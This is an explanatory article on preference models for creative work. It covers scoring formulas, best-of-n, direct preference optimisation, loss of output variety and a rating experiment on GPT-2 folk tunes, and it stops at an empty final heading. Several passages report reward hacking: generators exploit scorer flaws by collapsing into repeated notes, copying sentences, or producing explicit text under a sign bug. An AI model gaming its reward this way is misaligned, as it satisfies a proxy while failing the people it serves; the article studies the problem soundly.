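# Preference Models for Creative Work: Scoring Generated Text, Music and Images by Human Taste

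## How a preference model is trained and used

A preference model is a neural network that predicts which of two pieces of work a person would prefer. Researchers show people pairs of stories, tunes or pictures, record which one each person picks, and adjust the network until its predictions fit those choices. The model can then give any new piece a score. A developer can use the scores to find the best items in a large batch, or to train another model to produce work that scores well. Many papers call it a reward model, because the score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to do what scored well.

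The model that produces the work is the generator. The most familiar kind is a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. It writes by randomly drawing one token after another from those estimates, so the same request for a poem can yield a hundred different poems, some much better than others. Generators of music and pictures have the same random element. A generator's probabilities measure how typical a poem is of the text it learned from, not how much a reader will enjoy it.

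In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare video clips, a second or two long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of this feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a language model, GPT-2.

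### Why people compare instead of grading

People are inconsistent when asked to give a mark out of ten. Two raters may give the same story different scores, and a rater who has just read three bad stories may well mark the fourth generously. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people had difficulty making consistent fine distinctions when they had to give an absolute number, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning their preferences.

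One drawback of comparisons is that a choice between two stories carries at most one bit of information, however long the stories are. Ziegler and colleagues therefore asked raters to pick the best of four, to get more information from each reading of the prompt. Comparisons can also be difficult. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a short account of the same work, gives the example of summaries. A person may be sure whether a summary is accurate or repetitive, but must still weigh one kind of fault against another to decide which of two summaries is better. Judging between poems or songs is mostly this kind of weighing. In the robot and Atari work, raters could call two clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or decline to compare them, which removed the pair from the data.

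### From choices to a score

A pile of choices is not yet a score. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and which, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), still dominates current practice. It assumes that every output a has a single score r(a), and that the chance of a beating b depends only on the difference between their scores:

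P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If a and b have equal scores, each has a 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, chance of winning. If a scores 1 higher than b, its chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

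The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing without the score of another output for the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the slightly stronger result that even adding a different amount for each prompt does not change any prediction. So if people only compare answers to the same prompt, their choices do not determine how a sonnet about rain should score relative to a limerick about a dentist. Teams set the zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained scorers for summaries of Reddit posts and shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

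To train the network, one needs a number that says how badly its scores fit the choices people made. This number, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual choice, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

Suppose the network's score for a is 1 higher than its score for b, which implies a probability of 0.73 that a person will pick a. The loss on that comparison is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks a, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick b. Training then shifts the gap in favour of whichever output won, in proportion to the probability the network had given to the loser: 0.27 when a wins and 0.73 when b wins. If a hundred people judge the same pair and 73 of them pick a, these adjustments cancel at a gap of 1, so the gap should settle there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that this is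 logistic regression on score differences.

One adjustment accounts for raters' mistakes. Under the plain formula, when two scores differ by 10, the weaker output has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being preferred, so a single careless click on such a pair produces a very large loss. But people make mistakes at some steady rate, however unequal the pair is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, which gives even a much weaker output a 5% chance of winning.

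### Turning a language model into a scorer

Scoring stories requires a good deal of knowledge of language, which a few thousand comparisons can't teach, so developers compute r(a) with a modified version of an existing language model. The original model converts a text into a list of several thousand numbers, and its final layer turns that list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an online post on what one such scorer had learned, describes replacing the final layer, which outputs some 50,000 numbers, with a layer that outputs one. Stiennon and colleagues did this with a model that had already been trained to write summaries. The new layer starts with random weights, so the scores are meaningless at first. Training runs both outputs of a comparison through the same network, subtracts one score from the other, computes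 the loss and adjusts the weights.

The post's author suspects that the model already had most of what the scorer uses before it was trained on comparisons, and that this training mainly recombines it, though he calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) gives the same loss for music, with a piece of music in place of the summary.

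### Judging models that give reasons

A scorer of this kind returns only a number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the label on a comparison records which story won, but not whether it won for its dialogue, its ending or its length. A network trained only on such labels tends to learn surface features that happen to correlate with winning.

A judging model that gives reasons, or generative reward model, works differently. It is a language model that reads the prompt and both outputs, writes an assessment, and finishes with a verdict, A or B. *CAMEL* (2026) explains how to get a probability out of it: look at how likely the model was to write A, and how likely to write B, at that last step. A developer can read the assessment, and the writing gives the model room to work through questions such as whether a plot hangs together. (Nothing guarantees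 that the reasons on the page are the ones that settled the verdict.)

A judge that writes assessments uses more computing time than a scorer, and longer assessments take more. To find the best of 100 poems, a scorer reads each poem once, while a judge that compares two at a time has to write at least 99 assessments. The judge's verdict can also depend on which poem came first, which can't happen when a scorer reads one poem at a time. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) tested a model that reads both outputs together, running it on each pair in both orders. The average of the two results was more accurate than either order alone. The model beat an ordinary scorer on most of the paper's tests, but the two did about equally well on Reward Bench, a relatively easy public test.

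Some recent designs mix the two. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model writes out its reasoning, and a scorer reads it together with the outputs and gives each output a score. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) has the model write out its reasoning about each output before scoring it, and extends the Bradley–Terry formula to treat that reasoning as a hidden variable. Both keep the assumption that a preference comes down to a difference between two scores. The written reasoning gives the model more to base each score on, but the score is still a single number.

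### What a developer does with the scores

The simplest way to use a preference model is best-of-n. The developer generates n outputs for the same prompt, scores them all with the preference model and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no further training of the generator, but it takes n times as much compute to run.

Best-of-n also changes the generator's behaviour less than one might expect, and every output is still one the original generator wrote unaided. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier best-of-n is to produce an output than the original generator is, averaged over many best-of-n outputs. Zero means no change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. The result is 0.6 for n = 4, about 6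 for n = 1,000, and only about 10 for n = 60,000.

Developers can also use the scores to filter training data. They score every text in a collection, discard those below a cutoff and train the generator on the rest. The texts may come from people or from the generator itself. If they come from the generator, it learns to produce in one attempt the kind of text that best-of-n would find by generating many candidates. A strict cutoff leaves less data and less variety.

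Reinforcement learning goes further and builds the scorer into the generator's training. The generator writes something, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs likelier, over and over. With nothing to hold it back, the generator drifts towards whatever the scorer overrates. The standard objective therefore charges it for leaving home:

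maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π0)

Here π0 is the original generator, π is the one in training, y is an output, E[r(y)] is the average score of π's outputs, and β sets the size of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the scorer was trained on, so that the scores stay meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their raters judged only the style of a continuation.

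This objective has an exact solution. The best possible π gives each output a probability proportional to

π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

If we call this solution π*, we can rewrite the objective in one line of algebra as a constant minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*. If the original generator was equally likely to write two poems whose scores differ by 1, π* makes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. Even this optimum only reweights what the original generator could already write, so a poem with π0(y) = 0 still has probability zero, whatever its score.

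Actual training only approaches this ideal, and it is unclear how much protection the penalty gives. Gao and colleagues used a large scorer as a stand-in for people and found that the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. For a given distance from the original generator, it did not improve the large scorer's score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

Direct preference optimisation does without the separate scorer. Rafailov and colleagues took the solution above and turned it round. If π is the best generator for some score r, then the score must be

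r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π0(y)) + a constant

and the constant is the same for every output to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only differences between scores, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the comparisons and the two generators:

loss = −log σ( β · log(π(chosen)/π0(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π0(rejected)) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as before. Training on this loss makes chosen outputs likelier and rejected ones less likely, relative to the original generator. It pushes hardest on pairs that the current generator has the wrong way round; when the researchers removed that weighting, the generator could degenerate. The developer no longer has to train a scorer or to generate new outputs during training. With language models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method matched or beat reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment,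 summarising and single-turn dialogue. Herremans and Roy list several music generators that already use it. Skipping the scorer does not remove the danger of pushing too far, however: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with methods of this family, taking GPT-4's verdicts as the measure.

### Pairwise accuracy and its limits

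Researchers test a preference model on comparisons held out of its training data. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the output that the person chose. Guessing gives 50%, and the practical ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree with one another. On summaries of news articles, the larger preference model built by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with their labellers 66.5% of the time, while the labellers agreed among themselves 66.9% of the time. On Reddit summaries, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8.

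A figure like this measures the scorer on a fixed set of pairs. Optimisation searches for the highest-scoring outputs anywhere, including ones that the scorer gets wrong. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, the scorer gave the answer "France's capital is Paris" a much higher score when it was wrapped in "Thank you" and "No problem!", and it gave lower scores to anything with a web address in it. A reader of the post then counted the web addresses in the training comparisons. In 940 pairs only the rejected reply contained one, and in 199 only the preferred reply did. The rule "web addresses are bad" is therefore right for more than four in five of those pairs, and it raises the scorer's accuracy. But it is a useless rule for a generator to learn, because removing a reply's sources does not improve it.

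Stiennon and colleagues found the same effect with human judges. They trained a series of generators against an earlier version of their scorer, optimising each more heavily than the last, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse while their predicted scores stayed high. Eventually the scorer's predictions ran opposite to what people preferred. This is called over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that how soon it sets in depends partly on how many comparisons the scorer learned from.

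Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this matters for reinforcement learning. A scorer could have perfect accuracy while giving gibberish a very low score and giving nearly equal scores to all the poems the generator is at all likely to write. The generator would then get almost no signal about which of its own poems to favour, and would learn very slowly. In the paper's analysis, the minimum training time grows tenfold for each thousandfold drop in the variance of the scores, and a much less accurate scorer can train the generator faster if its scores are better spread. Part of the proof covers only a simplified generator, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the same conclusion.

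Best-of-n avoids this weakness because it uses only the order of the scores, so a tiny gap works as well as a large one. For moderate n, its outputs also stay close to those of the original generator. Accuracy should therefore be a better guide for best-of-n, and on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for preference models, it strongly predicted how well a scorer performed at that task. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the scorer and the generator came from the same family of models. Razin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, because a scorer that clearly separates one generator's likely outputs may barely separate another's.

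## Why generation alone gives plausible results, and what selection adds

During training, a language model's loss at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that among stories with the same opening, 60% end in a reconciliation, 39% in a death and 1% in an ending no reader would have guessed. The model's loss is lowest if it produces these endings in the same proportions. If it produced the surprising ending 20% of the time, its loss would be higher, even if every reader liked that ending most.

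The training text includes mediocre work as well as good work. If one poem in a hundred is excellent, a model that matched the text perfectly would write an excellent poem about one time in a hundred. Always choosing the most likely token doesn't help, since it tends to produce a conventional poem rather than a good one.

The losses on all the tokens in a poem add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole poem, so training does take account of the whole, but only of how probable it is. In a detective story whose clues don't fit together, every sentence can still follow plausibly from the ones before. The story's loss may be only slightly higher than a sound story's, while a reader who reaches the last chapter will feel cheated. No term in the loss measures this kind of quality, which depends on the finished piece. A preference model is at least an attempt to measure it,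 because it is trained on people's choices between finished pieces.

### Whether better prompts or better training could do the job

Asking a model for a good poem works to some extent, because the training text contains clues about quality, such as a prize announcement, a famous name or an admiring review. A model can learn that better writing tends to follow these clues. But plenty of bad stories also come with admiring introductions, and a model asked for a prize-winning story will write the typical story that follows such a description. The prompt raises the average quality, but some stories will still be better than others, and a scorer can be used to pick the better ones.

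A developer could instead train only on excellent work. If quality follows a bell curve and the developer keeps the best tenth of the texts, their average quality is 1.75 standard deviations above the old average. (About two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its middle.) A generator that matched those texts perfectly would average that level on its first attempts. But someone has to find the best tenth, and for millions of texts that probably requires a preference model, so selection still happens, but before training. The new generator's poems would also still vary in quality, so picking the best of 16 with perfect judgement would bring the result to about 2.7 standard deviations above the old average.

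The most serious objection is that further selection may be redundant, because preference training has already built a scorer's judgements into current chat models. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes often about generative models, partly answers this in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*. Gwern complains that research on preference learning mostly predicts mass popularity and treats disagreement between people as noise, and says that ordinary people who rate poems prefer those from the tuned models. If so, the objection is right about readers with average taste, whose preferences the default output already serves. Readers with different taste have more to gain from further selection by a different scorer.

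### How far the best of n lies above the average

In an idealised case, the quality of a generator's poems, as one reader would judge it, follows a normal distribution, the bell curve used above, and each poem is an independent draw. With perfect judgement, the best of 4 poems is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. A poem at 1.77 is better than about 96% of what the generator writes. The gain from selecting among n poems grows slowly, roughly like √(2 log n) when n is large, so the best of 1,000 is on average only 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

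No scorer matches the reader's taste perfectly, so let ρ be the correlation between its scores and that taste. A poem that scores z standard deviations above average is, on average, ρz standard deviations above average in quality, so the gain from selection is multiplied by ρ. With ρ = 0.71, choosing the best of 16 poems gives an expected gain of 0.71 × 1.77, or about 1.25 standard deviations.

Gao and colleagues analyse a simple case that shows why only part of a gain in score is a gain in quality. The score is the true quality plus independent random noise, so selection favours both good poems and lucky ones, in proportion to the variances of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, the correlation ρ between score and quality is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the scores spread 1.41 times as widely as the quality does. The top score out of 16 is then about 2.5 standard deviations of quality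 above average, and on average half of that gain is quality and half is noise.

Under the same assumptions, correlation also determines pairwise accuracy. A scorer with ρ = 0.71 agrees with the reader on 75% of random pairs, and one with ρ = 0.5 agrees on 67%. Picking the best of 100 with the weaker scorer gives the same 1.25 as picking the best of 16 with the better one. So eight points of accuracy improve the result about as much as six times the computing.

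All this assumes that the scorer is equally reliable at every level of quality. That is least likely to be true among the highest scores, which are the ones best-of-n selects. The scorer's training data includes few comparisons between outstanding poems, and there may be a limit to how good a limerick can get. The scorer may also greatly overrate some rare oddities. Suppose one poem in 200 contains a quirk that puts its score above every poem without it, while the reader finds such poems 2 standard deviations worse than average. Best-of-n then picks a quirky poem whenever there is one, which happens 2% of the time with 4 poems, 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000.

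| Poems generated | Perfect scorer | Scorer with ρ = 0.71 | Same scorer, with the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.78 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.30 | −1.97 |

*Expected quality of the selected poem, in standard deviations above the generator's average.*

A test on random pairs would hardly notice the quirk, since it affects only about one pair in a hundred.

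### When higher scores stop meaning better work

The last column of the table is an invented case of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured the real thing in 2022. They had their stand-in for people, a scorer with 6 billion parameters, label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller scorers on most of those labels, and then optimised outputs against the small scorers while tracking what the large one made of them. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the improvement in the large scorer's score followed these curves:

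best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 16, as it roughly does in the table, the gain would last until n was about 4,200. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n = 60,000.

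They interpret α as partly reflecting ordinary noise, which reduces the gain from selection but never makes selection lower quality. If this noise were the only problem, quality would keep rising with the score. Quality fell, so something else must happen at high scores, and they attribute β mostly to this. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a scorer may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

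Larger scorers had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. A generator five times as large gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence can't show which method has optimised more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation. In that study, correcting for length didn't fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

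Researchers usually give the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their example is a generator with only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. However large n is, best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which doubles that output's probability. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n samples are very unlikely to contain a repeat.

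The same paper shows that the scorer ranks a best-of-n output above a fresh sample from the original generator at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the fresh sample is one of n + 1 draws that are all equally likely to be the best. The limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16, so further samples add little by this measure after the first dozen or so.

The 2022 curves did not show how far one can safely optimize with a given number of human comparisons. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed that the achievable gain grows like the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their argument treats outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and give no information about any others, so even a perfect learner can at most find the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of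 2M normal draws grows like the square root of log M.

The selection arithmetic also applies here, with comparisons in place of samples. It implies that a developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can increase KL divergence by only a fixed amount before further optimisation risks making the output worse.

Aouad and colleagues tested the idea with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter scorer in place of people. For their smallest scorer, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain for that scorer. The square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better with larger scorers and noise-free labels. A straight line explained only 57%. They haven't yet tested the idea with human preferences.

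### Selection needs variety

The gains above are measured in standard deviations of quality across the generator's own outputs. If that spread halves, so does the gain, and if the generator writes essentially the same poem 16 times, picking the best one achieves nothing.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured how much variety chat models produce. The researchers collected 1,100 prompts that should draw different answers from different people, writing 100 themselves and taking 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models. Two answers counted as different only if someone who had read one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names did not count as different. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs made these decisions. It agreed with people on 79% of held-out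 pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix.

GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers in ten tries, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. By the arithmetic above, the best of 3 gives a gain of 0.85 and the best of 10 gives 1.54, so a developer who draws ten samples may get little more than half of the expected benefit. This estimate is too pessimistic because it treats all versions of the same answer as equally good. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers the paper prints. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars.

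Smaller models often gave more varied answers. Gemma 2 averaged 5.7 distinct answers with 2 billion parameters and 3.0 with 27 billion. But variety alone isn't enough. The smallest Llama model gave the highest number of distinct answers, 6.7, but scored worse than GPT-4o on a measure that also counted quality.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and all of them had been trained as assistants, so the benchmark can't show which part of that training reduced the variety. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the stages by having versions of Tulu 3, a family of open models, continue poems. It measured how different the continuations were from one another, on a scale where 100% means entirely unrelated. The base model, trained only to predict text, scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example conversations, then to 10.8% after direct preference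 optimisation. Each stage roughly halved the variety, so preference training is only part of the explanation.

Fine-tuning need not have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can leave a model with either less or more variety than the texts it is meant to imitate, depending on the model and the data. That fits the argument at the start of this section, since training to predict text should reproduce its variety. Preference training has a different objective, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of the loss of variety to the people who supply the preferences.

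Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. To test whether this affects preference data, researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and calculated each answer's probability under a base model. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. In the model they fitted, log-probability per token had a weight of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another (both ±0.07).

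The consequence follows from the earlier formula for the best possible generator under a KL penalty, π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Let the score be the true quality plus α times log π0(y), where α is the weight that people put on familiarity. Substituting this gives

π0(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(y)/β)

Suppose the original generator produces three equally funny jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the proportions become 78%, 20% and 2%. If α is four times β, the most familiar joke's share is 97%. Because the jokes are equally funny, these shifts are due only to familiarity, and they would occur even if the scorer predicted the raters perfectly.

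The measurement is weaker support for this than it may seem. The weight of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so putting 0.57 into the formula would not give the size of the effect. Two equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, and if the more probable one is clearer, raters who prefer it are not simply favouring the familiar. Finally, HelpSteer consists mainly of ordinary requests to an assistant rather than stories or poems.

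### Getting the variety back

The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the temperature, which evens out the token probabilities before each draw. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern argues that preference-trained models write much the same thing at every temperature, which makes best-of-n less effective. The claim about temperature is probably too strong, since Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that changing it could still improve the balance between variety and quality.

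In *NoveltyBench*, telling models to give unique answers had only a marginal effect on variety, and so did rewording the question each time. Leaving the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one worked much better, and brought all three models tested roughly up to the variety of the eight researchers. The models can evidently produce other answers, but rarely do so when each answer is generated independently.

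Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking the model for five responses and the probability of each, a technique they call verbalized sampling. In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as the output from a direct request. People rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average was 1.83 for direct requests and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. But a plain request for a list of jokes already scored 2.93. Asking for probabilities seemed to add more for poems, which scored 2.39 with verbalized sampling and 2.07 with a plain list.

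*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the technique independently and concluded that it was about as good as simply asking for all the answers, if not worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the technique scored anywhere from six points better to six points worse, depending on the model and on where the instruction was placed. For a developer who wants candidates to choose from, asking for several different answers at once seems to provide much of the benefit.

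Other researchers change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that keeps good, rare responses when choosing training pairs, and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

### Gwern's case for search and curation

Gwern's essay *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025) argues for selection in terms of information. It describes slop as generated work that adds nothing for the reader, often has visible flaws and took its maker little effort. A picture that could be replaced by its prompt with no loss isn't informative. Whether work is slop depends on how much a person's choices contribute, which Gwern measures in bits. Picking one of two equally likely options adds one bit, and picking one of four adds two.

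By this count, a blogger who types a prompt of one to three words and takes the first picture contributes fewer than 10 bits. Gwern then adds up the choices behind one illustration made with the image generator Midjourney. The prompt contributed at most 20 bits, and five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images contributed another 20. A personal profile built from over 9,000 ratings added 13, a style reference picture added 9, and some editing added about 3. The total is under 65 bits, about six times the blogger's contribution, but Gwern estimates that the illustration took closer to a hundred times the effort.

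Gwern acknowledges that the count is rough. The figure for the profile looks the least secure, because it is the logarithm of the number of ratings, and it isn't clear why that should measure what 9,000 choices contribute to one picture. A more basic problem is that the count measures information rather than quality. Someone who picked among the four pictures at random would add two bits each round without improving the result. Selection helps only if it follows someone's taste, or a scorer that predicts it. Gwern suggests testing the theory by showing people pictures from different stages of the process and asking which they like, but reports no such test.

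In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, an overview of work up to the first half of 2025, Gwern describes a similar approach to text, in which a prompt has the model generate ideas, rank them and select among them. Gwern says that models have only recently become good enough for this to yield work worth keeping, and thinks that intensive search combined with personalisation is critical to getting beyond slop. This is one experienced user's judgement, but it fits the arithmetic. If a scorer trained on the general public correlates at only 0.3 with an unusual reader's taste, using it to pick the best of 16 poems gains that reader 0.53 standard deviations. A scorer trained on the reader's own choices would gain 1.25 from the same poems if its correlation reached 0.71.

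## One listener's ratings of folk tunes

When Ziegler and colleagues applied preference training to GPT-2 in 2019, they began with style. The model continued short book passages by about 24 tokens. Hired raters saw four continuations and picked the happiest or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. After 5,000 choices, raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Collecting 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement, and for happiness 2,500 were enough.

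OpenAI trained a summarisation model on 60,000 human choices, and it mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers disagreed, finding the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a rater in a hurry can check a copied sentence at a glance. OpenAI concluded that raters were simply choosing the summaries that copied, a shortcut the scorer learned from them and the generator then learned from the scorer.

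In the follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent out the work in large batches. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. Someone who trains a scorer on their own choices doesn't need to get raters to agree with anyone else, because the rater is also the audience. Gwern tried this from November 2019 to January 2020, using OpenAI's released code, and describes the attempt in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*.

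### From poems to tunes

Gwern started with poetry and gave it up after a few rounds. Most of the generated poems were modernist and had no formal structure, so he had to judge them largely by their meaning, which was slow. Each poem also had its own flaws, and fixing them would have required knowledge of the world, which he doubted a scorer could learn from choices between pairs alone. Music seemed easier because one of its worst faults was repetition, which a scorer ought to be able to detect.

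The tunes were in ABC notation, a way of writing folk music as ordinary text. K:G puts a tune in G major, A2 is an A held for two units of time, and a vertical bar ends a measure. A whole tune fits easily within the amount of text GPT-2 can read at once. For *GPT-2 Folk Music*, Gwern trained the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on 205,304 different pieces from two online collections, and found the results quite pleasant.

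An earlier version of this generator kept adding stray spaces, which made some tunes unplayable. Hundreds of ratings against such tunes didn't fix the problem. The likely cause was GPT-2's set of tokens, which is designed for text spaced like English. ABC doesn't need spaces, so Gwern deleted them all from the training data, and the tunes improved at once.

### Twenty-three rounds of rating

In each round, Gwern rated pairs of generated tunes, retrained the scorer on all the ratings so far, and ran reinforcement learning against it. He then rated tunes from that run, including the bad ones, so that retraining could correct the scorer's mistakes. A script played about ten seconds of each tune. He could make about 200 ratings in an hour before he needed a break. He couldn't do anything else while rating, because he would forget the first tune before the second finished.

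After about 23 rounds, Gwern had rated 7,429 pairs by hand, which took over 40 hours. The true number is somewhat lower because he recorded each tie as two ratings, one for each tune. The script rated many other pairs automatically. A tune lost if it wouldn't play or if it contained a pattern from a blacklist he had compiled from earlier failures. These automatic ratings brought the total to 25,508.

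Some of the trouble came from the code, which OpenAI had written for English prose. It gave a fixed score of −1 to any output without a full stop in the right place. Tunes in ABC rarely contain full stops, so every tune scored −1 until Gwern found the rule and removed it. Ziegler and colleagues had a different bug, which reversed the signs of both the score and the KL penalty. Their instructions told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, so by the end of training the model was writing fluent, sexually explicit text.

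The main problem was that the runs collapsed. Early ones lasted about 3,000 steps and later ones up to 9,000, but eventually the generator would produce little except one note or short figure, repeated to the end of the tune. The scorer rated these tunes highly. Blacklisting the pattern didn't help for long, because the next run would settle on a slightly different one. Ziegler and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the KL penalty and their model wrote "easily easily easily".

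Gwern had weakened this penalty, cutting β from 0.15 to 0.02, because the original value seemed to stop the generator from producing anything new. When he strengthened it again, the generator stayed stable for longer and then collapsed abruptly.

### The blind test

Gwern stopped the last run at about 7,000 steps, shortly before he expected it to collapse. He compared its tunes with those of the generator before preference training, using a script that played up to 20 seconds of each tune and hid which generator had written it. He preferred the trained generator's tune in 93 of 210 comparisons, which is 44%, not the 46% he reports.

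If training had made no difference, the number of wins in 210 comparisons would average 105, with a standard deviation of √(210 × 0.25), or 7.2. A result at least as far from 105 as the observed 93 wins would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the test doesn't show that training made the tunes worse. But the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 38% to 51%, so any improvement was probably very small. A generator that won 60% of the time would average 126 wins.

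This tested one generator from one run, and it doesn't show how good the scorer was. Comparing best-of-16 tunes from the original generator with tunes picked at random would have been a more direct check. It would also have avoided reinforcement learning, which kept failing.

### What went wrong

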